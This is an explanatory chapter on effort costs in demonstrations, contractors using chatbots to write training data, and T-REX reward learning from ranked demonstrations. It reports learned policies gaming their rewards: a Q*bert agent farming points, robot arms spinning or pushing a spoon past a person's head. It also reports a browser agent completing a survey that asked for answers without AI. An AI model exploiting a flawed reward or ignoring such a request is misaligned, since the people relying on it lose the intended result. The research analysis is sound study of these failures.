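*Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation* (Molina-Sanchez, Missiroli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like the one with the motorized stick. Participants wore an *exosuit*, a soft harness with motors that help bend the elbows. Each came for two sessions at least 15 days apart, one with the motors on and one with them off. Half had the assisted session first.

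In one task, 30 people made 60 choices between lifting a light box for £1 and lifting a heavy one for £3 to £7. Their muscles worked less and they reported less fatigue with the motors on, although the difference in fatigue shrank from about 5 points on a 100-point scale at the start to less than 2 at the end.

In the effort model, the log odds of choosing the heavy box are

β × (extra pay − λ × extra effort)

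If the motors reduce the extra effort, people should be more willing to lift the heavy box, but an additional pound of pay should have the same effect on the log odds of choosing it as before. Higher pay made people much more likely to choose the heavy box and, as predicted, the size of this effect did not differ significantly between sessions. This supports treating effort as a separate amount that people subtract from the reward.

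The first prediction held only in part. Among people whose first session was assisted, the share of heavy choices stayed steady during the session with the motors on and fell during the session with them off. Among people who started without assistance, the motors did not significantly affect how choices changed during a session. A model with one fixed effort cost per lift does not explain why the order mattered, especially when the sessions were at least two weeks apart. The groups were small, so the effect of order needs replication before anyone relies on it.

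The experiment also casts doubt on measuring effort directly. Electrodes recorded how hard the muscles worked in each lift, but the change in a person's fatigue rating afterward was predicted by the weight of the box, not by muscle activity. People chose the heavy box less often as their total muscle activity and fatigue increased, but the two together did not account for the effect of the motors on choices. Engineers who subtract measured muscle activity may therefore be subtracting something quite different from the effort cost that guided the demonstrator. They also cannot assume that a motor that halves the muscles' work halves the effort cost, as the calculation for the cup requires.

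### Whose effort it will be

Adding effort back is right when the machine takes over all of it. This applies to a robot that carries coffee by itself, and to a language model that learns from paid writers. In other cases, people continue to bear some of the cost after the machine takes over. The machine should then maximize

R − λ × (costs that people still bear) − (the machine's own costs)

The last term covers things like electricity and wear. The second term can change which path the robot should take even when the demonstrations stay the same. Suppose 5 of path A's 6 points of effort come from waiting for the coffee and 1 comes from the strain of holding the stick, while path B has 1 point of each. The person still has to wait when the robot carries the cup, so A is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and B is worth 7 − 1 = 6, and the robot should take B. If most of path A's effort came from strain, the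 robot should take A.

Morales and colleagues give two examples in which the user bears most of the burden. A navigation app suggests a route, but the driver still has to sit in the car, so the app should learn which routes drivers find burdensome and avoid them. A financial planning program may treat saving $5 on memberships as easier than raising a salary by $1,000. If its designers left the user's effort out of the calculation, it might recommend the raise to everyone.

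Amin and colleagues also divide a person's reward into two parts, but they do so to carry one part over to new tasks. That part stays the same across tasks and includes things like health, money and courtesy to pedestrians. The other part belongs to the current task, such as parking a car. Reusing the stable part makes sense for courtesy, but if the person also dislikes tiring movements in every task, the machine will learn to avoid those movements too, even though that dislike may be about the person's own body.

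Judgments do not automatically settle this question either. Someone comparing short clips of two paths may ignore a wait that would annoy them in daily life, so engineers need to make the waiting time visible if it matters. People who correct a robot may also leave a small error alone because fixing it is too much trouble.

### Why people may want a car to drive more cautiously than they do

Basu and colleagues found that passengers prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do. This looks like the cup example, but effort can explain the preference only if driving defensively takes more effort.

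To see why, assume that people want the same things as drivers and as passengers. As drivers, they choose their own style, so

R(own) − λC(own) > R(defensive) − λC(defensive)

As passengers, they prefer the defensive style, so R(defensive) > R(own). Together these give

λ × [C(defensive) − C(own)] > R(defensive) − R(own) > 0

The extra effort of driving defensively therefore has to outweigh its advantage. That effort is probably not physical, because turning the wheel and pressing the pedals take little force in either style, and a defensive driver probably brakes and changes lanes less often. If physical effort were the main factor, people who no longer had to drive might want their car to drive more aggressively than they did.

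Time is a better candidate, since defensive driving can take longer. But passengers lose that time too, so it could explain the difference only if waiting bothers them less than it bothers drivers, perhaps because they can read. Another possible burden is self-restraint, since a driver who leaves a long gap has to put up with other cars moving into it and may find it tiring to keep backing off. The preference alone isn't enough to estimate how large any of these burdens is.

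It is at least as plausible that people want different things when they are not driving. A passenger cannot anticipate braking as well as a driver can, so abrupt driving may be less comfortable. Passengers may also want a longer gap because they trust the car less than they trust themselves, and this preference could change as they gain confidence in the car. Some people may choose a defensive style because they mistakenly believe it is their own.

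Researchers could test the effort explanation by giving drivers a cruise control that keeps whatever distance they select. If people who normally follow closely then select a long gap, the effort of keeping that distance was probably why they didn't do it themselves. If they still select a short gap, that effort is not why they follow closely.

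## Paid writers who cut corners or use a language model

To demonstrate good behavior for a chatbot, a contractor writes the answer an ideal assistant would give to a question or instruction. Engineers then train a language model to reproduce such answers. This is behavioral cloning, where the state is all the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word.

Developers often hire these writers through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge and Outlier among the platforms that recruit contractors to write prompts and grade outputs for companies like OpenAI and Meta. The time a contractor spends revising an answer depends a good deal on how the job pays.

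### What a fee per answer rewards

Suppose a company pays a fee w for each answer that passes review. If an answer takes t hours to write and has a chance q of passing, the writer earns

hourly income = w × q / t

Here are three ways of working for a fee of $10, with invented numbers.

| Way of working | Minutes | Chance of passing | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research the question and write a full answer | 40 | 98% | $14.70 |
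| Write a shorter answer that looks complete | 20 | 90% | $27.00 |
| Paste an answer from a language model | 5 | 80% | $96.00 |

The careful writer earns the least. A higher fee w doesn't change the order, because doubling w doubles all three incomes. The order changes only if reviewers reject many more of the quick answers.

Hourly pay removes the direct reward for speed, but a time limit can bring it back. One contractor told Bianet that a client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes lower pay for overtime. A contractor under such a limit has good reason to stop once an answer is acceptable instead of improving it.

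A judge who picks the better of two answers is in a different position. The full answer costs its writer an extra 20 minutes, but it costs the judge only some extra reading, and choosing it takes the same click as choosing the thin one. Judges can still save effort by not reading. Suppose a judge reads both answers 60 percent of the time, always chooses correctly after reading, and otherwise guesses. They pick the better answer

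0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent

of the time, so a majority of such judges will usually be right. If every writer chooses the 20-minute option, however, no number of demonstrations will include the 40-minute answer. Real judges in a hurry may do worse than guess, and some let a language model choose for them.

### Summaries written with ChatGPT in 2023

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated how many online workers were using a language model to do their tasks about six months after ChatGPT came out. The researchers reran part of an older experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers earned $1 for summarizing the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, or roughly $15 an hour. The original experiment had studied how information gets lost when people summarize it, so it needed summaries written by people.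 In the rerun, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

Existing detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero, one of the best known, recognized only 6 of 10 summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers trained their own classifier on the 16 original abstracts, 128 summaries people had written for the older experiment, and 320 summaries ChatGPT wrote from the task instructions. The classifier was right about 99 percent of the time on texts held back from training, and 97 percent when the abstracts were also new to it.

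The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46 percent) as machine-written when the researchers set the threshold at a probability of 50 percent, and 15 (33 percent) when they set it at 98 percent. Their published estimate of 33–46 percent is the range between these two results. It doesn't include sampling error, and the confidence intervals run from 20 to 61 percent.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting, which gave them a separate check because the classifier did not use these records. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Another 13 summaries were pasted but overlapped with the abstract by less than 10 percent, so the workers had probably copied them from somewhere else. The classifier flagged 10 of these. The check supports the estimate, but five typed summaries are too few to show that false alarms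 were rare.

### Asking workers not to use a model

The following month the group moved to Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). They first gave the summarizing task to 168 workers without mentioning language models, and estimated that 33 to 35 percent used one. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of request and three kinds of hurdle. The table gives the estimated share who used a model.

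| Request | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| No AI, and a warning of monitoring | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The strictest combinations reduced language model use by a little over 40%. With about 80 workers in each group, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Politely asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect.

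Asking workers afterward whether they had used a language model failed to identify most of those who had. The researchers had near-certain evidence against 31 workers, such as finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read and type. Only 11 of them admitted it, although the researchers had promised there would be no penalty for doing so.

To measure quality, the researchers marked the key terms in each abstract, such as who took part and what the treatment was, and counted how many the summary kept. Summaries that the classifier labeled as machine-written kept 40.1 percent of these terms, compared with 31.2 percent for the rest. Among the summaries labeled as human, those by workers who had been told not to use AI kept fewer key terms than the others (a drop of 6.2 percent). This may be because the ban led the least willing writers, who would otherwise have used ChatGPT, to write summaries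 themselves, rather than because it made anyone write worse.

These are early experiments. Showing the text as an image was an obstacle to using a chatbot in July 2023, but a worker can now give one a screenshot.

### Survey takers and professional data workers since 2025

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected a participant of using a language model if the person copied text out of the survey and pasted outside text in, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using a model. They suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

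The two sets of figures don't form a trend, because one comes from people writing about their own opinions and the other from people summarizing medical papers. The Mechanical Turk figure may also be less representative of ordinary workers than it seems, because about 41 percent of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that a few operators were running many accounts.

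For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from paid online workers. More than a third of those 100 had collected text to train machine-learning models. Forty-four of the 100 had seen signs that workers used a language model, and six of those 44 had kept such answers without special treatment. The count of 44 could be too high for researchers in general, because those with a bad experience were probably more likely to respond, or too low, because some respondents may have missed assisted answers in their data.

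There are documented cases among professional data workers, but no comparable rates. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an *Inc.* investigation of Scale AI, a data supplier then working for Google. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and GPT-generated "thought processes" in a program meant for experts. A former manager said there were too few people to track them down. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers.

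Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI to do their work. IBTimes Australia's summary of his report, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, mentions projects with more than 10,000 contractors. One worker said that people used AI "all the time". Many of these contractors were rating answers rather than writing them.

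HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews by *New Scientist*, describes a clearer case of assisted writing. A worker identified as Carol was terrified of losing her income and began using a language model to check her work against the guidelines. She then found it easier to run everything through one, and she now uses models to create scenarios and their accompanying files. In the formula, using a model first raised her chance of passing review and then reduced the time she spent.

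### What assisted writing does to a trained model

Text written with a language model's help is more uniform. In the Prolific experiment, summaries of the same abstract scored 45.6 percent on shared wording if they were labeled as machine-written and 27.1 percent otherwise. Xu and Malkin found that drone survey answers suspected of language model use also resembled each other more, although they covered more themes. Based on their percentages, however, about 41 of the 46 suspected participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the other 153 came from Prolific, so some of the difference may be between the two groups of workers.

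Training can exaggerate this uniformity. Suppose one chatbot writes 30 percent of the answers to some question and always opens with the same sentence, while people write the rest and use ten openings equally often. Each human opening then makes up 7 percent of the data. At a low temperature, which favors the most common choice, a model trained on these answers uses the chatbot's opening almost every time. The same setting let networks trained on weak chess players outplay them by removing the players' scattered blunders, but here it removes most of the human openings.

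Ten people who paste from the same chatbot may all paste the same false date, whereas ten people who research a question badly will probably make different errors. More data won't correct a shared error. A developer whose writers use a chatbot is also paying human wages for an older model's output, which it could have bought directly for much less.

Some researchers fear a worse outcome called *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of other models lose much of their ability. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, quoted in HuffPost Greece, calls this the worst case and doubts that it happens in practice, because even 10 percent human data may be enough to prevent it. Copied errors and a narrower range of styles are more likely. The researchers who studied online workers did not train models on the text they collected, so their results cannot show how much damage a given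 share of assisted answers does.

When paid writers use a language model, the dataset also no longer records what people would write. Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle personal data, and 29.6 percent of participants not suspected of using a language model wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1 percent of those who were suspected. A chatbot trained on the combined answers would underestimate how much people care about deletion, though differences between the two platforms may again account for part of the gap.

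### When assistance makes the data better

The key terms kept in the medical summaries are evidence for the opposite view, that assisted writing is often better than what the same workers would write alone. The human summaries reused more of the abstract's wording, which this measure favors, so it may understate the advantage of assisted writing. But it doesn't check whether a summary is true. The workers also chose whether to use a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much using one improved any worker's writing.

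Some writers know what a good answer looks like but find it tiring to write one. For them, a language model can work like the motor on the joystick, reducing the effort enough to make the better answer worth producing. The writer still has to read the draft and fix it, because a draft pasted unread reflects none of the writer's judgment, except perhaps in the choice of chatbot.

Whether paid writers can acceptably use a language model depends on what the data is for. If engineers only want good summaries, it doesn't matter who wrote them, and a weaker model may learn a great deal from a stronger one's text. It matters a lot if they want the new model to surpass the one the writers use, or to learn expert knowledge that no model has yet. It also matters in a study of how people write or what they believe, because even an excellent answer from a model would be wrongly recorded as a person's.

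Researchers are similarly divided. Of the 120 who answered the question in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, about half would accept help from a language model in some situations, most often for polishing grammar, and 12 percent would never accept it. A third mentioned studies where using a language model is part of the research.

### Buying fewer examples and checking them

Developers had doubts about bulk data before many of these measurements appeared. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2*, their paper on Meta's chatbot of that name, that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality. They set aside millions of those examples and used a much smaller set that they had collected from vendors under their own quality control. They stopped at 27,540 examples and say the results improved notably, but they report no controlled experiment that would separate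 the effect of better writing from other differences between the datasets.

They also compared 180 of the human answers with the trained model's answers, which were often as good. They concluded that they could spend more of their budget on comparing answers and less on writing them.

Recent reports suggest that grading has become a large part of the work. According to Fortune (2026), the 30,000 contractors Mercor hired in 2025 use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives Mercor's average pay as $105 an hour, with $50 for generalists, while a journalist who rated chatbot answers for Outlier told Nieman Lab that most projects paid $17 to $20. Contractors have to sign nondisclosure agreements, and job listings rarely name the developer, so outsiders can't tell how much of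 current models' training text comes from human writers.

### Detection, pay and task design

Text alone is weak evidence that someone used a model. According to IBTimes Australia, guidelines for reviewers on OpenAI projects forbid detection tools because "they are not reliable", and tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead. Alice, another worker interviewed by *New Scientist*, says she instructs the chatbot to avoid the usual signs.

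False accusations are also a problem when few people cheat. Suppose 8 percent of writers use a language model, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of honest writers. Out of 1,000 writers, it flags 72 who used a model and 46 who didn't, so about four in ten accusations are wrong.

Records of copying and pasting worked better in 2025, but they depend on people doing the pasting. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested browser agents, which can fill in web pages on their own. Perplexity's agent triggered paste events. Claude's left neither paste events nor ordinary keystrokes, which is itself suspicious for now. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude's agent refused in all 30 attempts, Gemini's never completed the survey, and Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30. Developers may be able to make cheating harder by changing how their agents behave, as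 long as workers don't switch to a more compliant one.

When Xu and Malkin blocked the paste function on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 percent of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4 percent gave answers that were irrelevant or consisted of a word like "yes". The effort model predicts this, because people who lose the easiest way of working move to the next easiest, which is not necessarily the careful one.

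Better pay can help if it gives people something to lose. A writer who cares only about money will use a model when

value of the time saved > chance of getting caught × cost of losing the job

Suppose using a language model saves a writer $5 worth of time per answer. If losing the job would cost the writer $2,000, a 1 in 400 chance of getting caught is enough to deter them. If the job is likely to end next week anyway, so that losing it costs only $50, the chance has to be 1 in 10. Alice complained that the companies pay starvation wages and drop people without warning, and both practices weaken the threat of dismissal. Good pay is evidently not enough to deter everyone, since two of Cox's sources had worked for Mercor, which says it removes anyone it catches. Pay also can't explain the gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk, because Xu and Malkin paid the same on both.

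Many researchers recommend short and interesting tasks, but the evidence for keeping them short is weak. Xu and Malkin suspected 2 percent of participants in a ten-minute survey and 8 percent in a five-minute one, and the difference could be due to chance.

A more promising change is for engineers to try each question on a current model first and pay people to write answers only where reviewers reject the model's. If a pasted answer then passes 10 percent of the time instead of 80, the income from pasting in the $10 example falls from $96 to $12 an hour, less than the careful writer earns. This fails if writers can use a stronger model than the one the engineers tried.

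The 20-minute answer would still pay better than the 40-minute one unless reviewers rejected more than half of such answers. To do that, they would have to read closely, which is more practical with a small dataset. Spending ten minutes on each of 27,540 answers would take 4,590 hours, or two to three people's work for a year. Reviewing a million answers in a year would take more than 90 people.

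## Learning a reward from demonstrations that people have ranked

People can rank path A above path B only if they have seen both, and often nobody has recorded path A. It may be too tiring to steer, or the joystick may not allow it. People then have only mediocre attempts to rank. A program can still use the ranking to learn a reward that reflects what makes one attempt better than another, then search for behavior that scores higher than any in the data. This is called *reward extrapolation*.

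Brown and colleagues designed T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) to learn a reward from *ranked demonstrations*, which a person or an automatic rule has ordered from worse to better. The demonstrations have to differ in quality, so clumsy ones that would harm behavioral cloning are useful here.

### How T-REX works

1. Someone ranks a small number of demonstrations from worst to best, by comparing pairs or by rating each one.
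2. The program picks two demonstrations at random and cuts a clip of the same length from each. It labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to every state in both clips, and the program adds up the rewards in each clip.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the better clip tends to get the higher total. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons, − Σ log P(better clip over worse clip), where P comes from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the two totals.

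5. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the learned reward, with no further human input.

Christiano and colleagues kept asking people for new comparisons as the policy improved, while T-REX uses a single ranking made beforehand.

Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but cutting them into clips produces thousands of training examples. Brown and colleagues used 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips for simulated robots and 6,000 pairs of slightly longer clips for most Atari games. Some labels are wrong because parts of a good demonstration can be bad. In the Atari games, the clip from the better demonstration never started earlier than the clip from the worse one. This rule worked better than choosing both starting points at random, probably because it favors rewards that rise as a game progresses.

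For the robots, they trained an *ensemble* of five reward networks on different random pairs and averaged their outputs. Averaging makes the reward less dependent on the quirks of any one network.

The networks receive states but not actions, so T-REX doesn't require a record of how the demonstrator moved the stick. A person who can steer along only one axis at a time can still provide useful recordings, as long as some of their attempts are better than others.

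### Three attempts at carrying a cup

Suppose a person makes three attempts to carry the cup. The program describes each by its progress toward the coaster, in tens of centimeters, and its number of spills. The reward is a weighted sum of the two.

| Behavior | Progress | Spills | Score with weights (1, −1) | Score with weights (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attempt | 2 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Middle attempt | 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
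| Best attempt | 5 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Unseen: going far without spilling | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Unseen: standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of weights rank the three attempts correctly. With weights (1, −1), an unseen path with a progress of 9 and no spills scores higher than every attempt, so a robot trained on this reward can do much better than the person did. With weights (0, −1), that path also scores higher than all three attempts, but standing still scores just as high and is much easier to learn.

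The training loss does not show which weights are right. It is 0.18 for (1, −1) and 0.75 for (0, −1), but only 0.10 for (0, −3), which ranks everything exactly as (0, −1) does. The attempts that got farther also spilled less, so the ranking does not show whether distance or spilling mattered.

If the person also ranks standing still below the middle attempt, that comparison rules out any weights that ignore progress, while (1, −1) still fits.

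### Results with programs as demonstrators

In the main experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement-learning programs and were ranked by their true scores. The results therefore measure how well T-REX works when the ranking has no errors.

The robots, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues grouped the demonstrations into sets of different quality. The table gives the distance traveled for the worst and best sets.

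| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst set | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | best set | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst set | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | best set | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst set | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | best set | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

Hopper came close to the best achievable distance even with the worst demonstrations. HalfCheetah crawled in its worst set of demonstrations, and the T-REX policy also crawled, but faster. With the better set for Ant, the policy did far worse than the best demonstration, and the learned reward was less closely related to the true one. For all three robots, the researchers added a standard penalty for forceful joint movements to the learned reward, so T-REX did not supply the whole reward. The penalty alone did not make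 the robots walk.

On Atari games, T-REX beat the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, T-REX scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. The researchers hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network couldn't base the reward on them. In five games, the learned reward tracked the true score well beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Space Invaders, the learned reward was highest for a screen with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

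The results for the other three games are less encouraging. In Hero, a maze game, the policy scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear win or loss, much as weights of (0, −1) reward standing still. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the score still rose from 800 to more than 32,000 because the policy found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. So a high score is not always evidence that the program learned what the demonstrator wanted.

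The Atari figures also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the best of three training runs for each game. Engineers who don't have the true score would need another way to choose the best run.

### People as demonstrators and as judges

Brown and colleagues tested how accurate a ranking has to be by repeatedly swapping neighbors in the ranking of the worst set of Hopper demonstrations. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 percent of pairs, which is about 5 of the 36 pairs that nine demonstrations form.

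They also ran two tests with people. In one, novices played five Atari games, and the researchers ranked 12 recordings of each game by true score. In the other, Mechanical Turk workers ranked the demonstrations that programs had produced in the main experiments.

| Who performed | Who ranked | Games in which T-REX beat the best demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | True score | 7 of 8 |
| Human novices | True score | 3 of 5 |
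| Programs | Human workers | 5 of 8 |

When novice players gave the demonstrations, the score in Video Pinball rose from their best of 4,210 to about 20,000, and scores in Q\*bert and Space Invaders also improved. The score fell from 1,360 to 551 in Ms. Pacman and from 2,600 to 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. These two games, like Hero, require players to find their way through a maze while balancing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. A reward that rises steadily with progress may be a poor guide when the right route sometimes leads backward.

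The workers watched two videos side by side, with a short description of the game, and chose the better performance or said they were unsure. Six workers voted on each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs without a clear winner. The majority labels agreed with the true score 88 percent of the time in Breakout but only 59 percent in Enduro, a racing game. Guessing would have given 50 percent. The Enduro policy trained from these labels scored almost nothing, compared with 587 when the ranking was perfect.

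It probably also matters which pairs people get wrong, because accuracy alone does not explain the results. With labels that were 63 percent accurate, the policy for Beam Rider, a shooting game, scored 3,457, slightly more than with a perfect ranking. In Pong, the labels were 80 percent accurate, but the policy did worse than the best demonstration. Mixing up two similar attempts does little harm, but ranking a terrible attempt above a good one could reverse what the network learns.

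Brown and colleagues plausibly regard the workers' accuracy as a lower bound for what demonstrators could achieve, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random. However, none of these experiments used human rankings of human demonstrations. They show that T-REX can handle human rankings and human demonstrations separately, but they don't show that people's judgments improve on their own performances.

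### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, a paper that also introduces a way to generate rankings with added noise, prove when a learned reward is good enough to beat the demonstrators. They assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The policy trained on it is guaranteed to beat the demonstrators' average return if

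best possible return − demonstrators' average return > Δ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and Δ is the largest difference between the learned policy and the best policy in the discounted total of any feature.

The right-hand side is a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible return. Differences in features can cost at most Δ, because the weights add up to no more than 1. An error of ε at every step adds up to

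ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

In the worst case, the learned reward is too low along the best path and too high along the path the policy takes, which doubles this amount. With a γ of 0.9 and a reward error of 0.01, the term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.2. If Δ is 0.1, the demonstrators have to fall short of the best possible return by more than 0.3. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 10, so a shortfall of 0.3 is small.

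The proof uses only the states that policies visit and the rewards there, so it also covers a robot with better controls than the demonstrator had. It also implies that, for a given error in the learned reward, poor demonstrators are easier to beat. However, poor demonstrations may well make that error larger.

Engineers cannot check the condition without knowing the true reward. ε also has to cover every state, including states no demonstration reached, where a learned reward is most likely to be wrong. If progress matters, weights of (0, −1) are badly wrong wherever the cup moves forward, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a robot trained on them.

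Syed and Schapire's earlier guarantee avoids this problem because it assumes the sign of each weight is known. A path with progress of 9 and no spills then beats the person's best attempt whatever the exact weights are. But as Brown, Goo and Niekum note, the method requires hand-built features and must solve the planning problem repeatedly. T-REX learns its features from the ranking and trains a policy only once.

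### How much a comparison rules out

A ranking narrows down the possible rewards. If a person prefers one attempt to another, the weights w have to satisfy

w · (features of the better attempt − features of the worse one) > 0

This removes exactly half of all possible weights, because reversing the signs of any weights that satisfy the condition gives weights that violate it. Brown, Goo and Niekum argue that each further random comparison removes, on average, half of the remaining weights, so k comparisons leave 1/2ᵏ of the original set. Removing 99 percent of the weights takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 comparisons, so seven are enough and leave 1/128, or about 0.8 percent.

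The calculation assumes, among other simplifications, that every wrong reward conflicts with equally many comparisons, but a nearly correct reward conflicts with few and tends to remain. With two features and comparisons in completely random directions, the average share of candidate rewards left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so seven comparisons leave 12.5 percent. Halving is a better approximation with many features, because most wrong weights then disagree with the true ones on about half of all comparisons.

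Real comparisons are not random either, as the paper acknowledges. The ranking of the three cup attempts leaves 45 percent of all possible directions for the weights, hardly better than the half left by a single comparison, because the attempts differ from each other in nearly the same way. Some of the remaining weights reward spilling, such as (2, 1), which gives the attempts scores of 7, 10 and 11. Adding an attempt that consists of standing still, and ranking it below the middle one, reduces the share to 30 percent. An unusual attempt can therefore rule out more weights than another ordinary one.

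Even so, a ranking contains information that a perfect demonstration lacks. If an expert always takes the best of three routes, a program using standard IRL may score the other two as equally bad, even if one is a slight detour and the other ends in a crash. With a ranking of all three, the program would learn to take the detour when the best route is blocked.

### A ranking with a missing comparison

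Kim and colleagues prove that a ranking method like T-REX can learn a badly wrong reward even when one demonstrator is perfect. Their example is a choice among three actions:

- One demonstrator always takes the best action.
- Two mediocre demonstrators nearly always take the second action, but occasionally take the best one.
- One bad demonstrator always takes the third action.

The data are three comparisons, ranking the perfect demonstrator and each of the two mediocre ones above the bad one. The rewards of the three actions must be nonnegative and add up to 1.

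Suppose the mediocre demonstrators take the best action 5 percent of the time. Putting all the reward on the best action gives a loss of 1.65, while putting it all on the second action gives 1.35, the lowest possible. The method therefore gives the second action all the reward and the best action none, because two comparisons favor the second action and only one favors the best.

The ranking method's error in this example is as large as it can be, and it stays that large however small the guaranteed error of the researchers' own method becomes. Their method keeps every reward consistent with a declared bound for each demonstrator, and it recovers the right answer here. But it starts with more information, because the perfect demonstrator's declared bound is 0, while the ranking method has no comparison between that demonstrator and the mediocre ones.

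T-REX normally trains on a complete ranking. If the two missing comparisons are added, the loss is lowest when all the reward is on the best action. Requiring rewards to add up to 1 also contributes to the error. Without that requirement, training could raise the rewards of the best and second-best actions together, and the data would not determine which is better. The proof therefore gives good reason to worry about gaps in a ranking, but it does not show that complete rankings are misleading.

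A more practical objection from the same paper is that a judge cannot always rank the demonstrators. If each is expert at a different part of a task and all are equally good overall, T-REX has no comparisons to learn from. Ranking short clips could avoid this problem in some tasks, since a judge may find that one person is better at lifting a cup and another at setting it down.

### Rewards that reflect the wrong feature

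A complete and accurate ranking can also produce a bad reward. Tien, He and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They generated runs of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, then ranked the runs by true reward. The 324 runs gave them 52,326 comparisons to train on.

| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
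|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored these failing policies above the successful ones trained on the true reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore optimized the learned reward as intended, and the reward itself was wrong. A lack of good examples was not the cause, because the training data included runs by the expert without any added random actions.

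In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement toward the back of the head instead of closeness to the mouth. The two rewards agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the robot gets more reward by continuing past the person's head. In the reaching task, faster joint movement happened to be weakly correlated with higher reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

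*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for this reliance on features that merely accompany good behavior. Testing the reward on more comparisons of the same kind does not reveal the problem, because the misleading feature predicts those correctly too. The problem appears during reinforcement learning, when the search for the highest score takes the robot into states that the training data do not cover.

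Tien and colleagues found that hiding irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, helped greatly in the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the network had used it in the wrong way. In another test with the feeding task, hiding relevant information about the food from the reward network cut the robot's success rate from 97 percent to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. If people judge a video partly by something the robot's sensors do not record, the reward network could fail in the same way.

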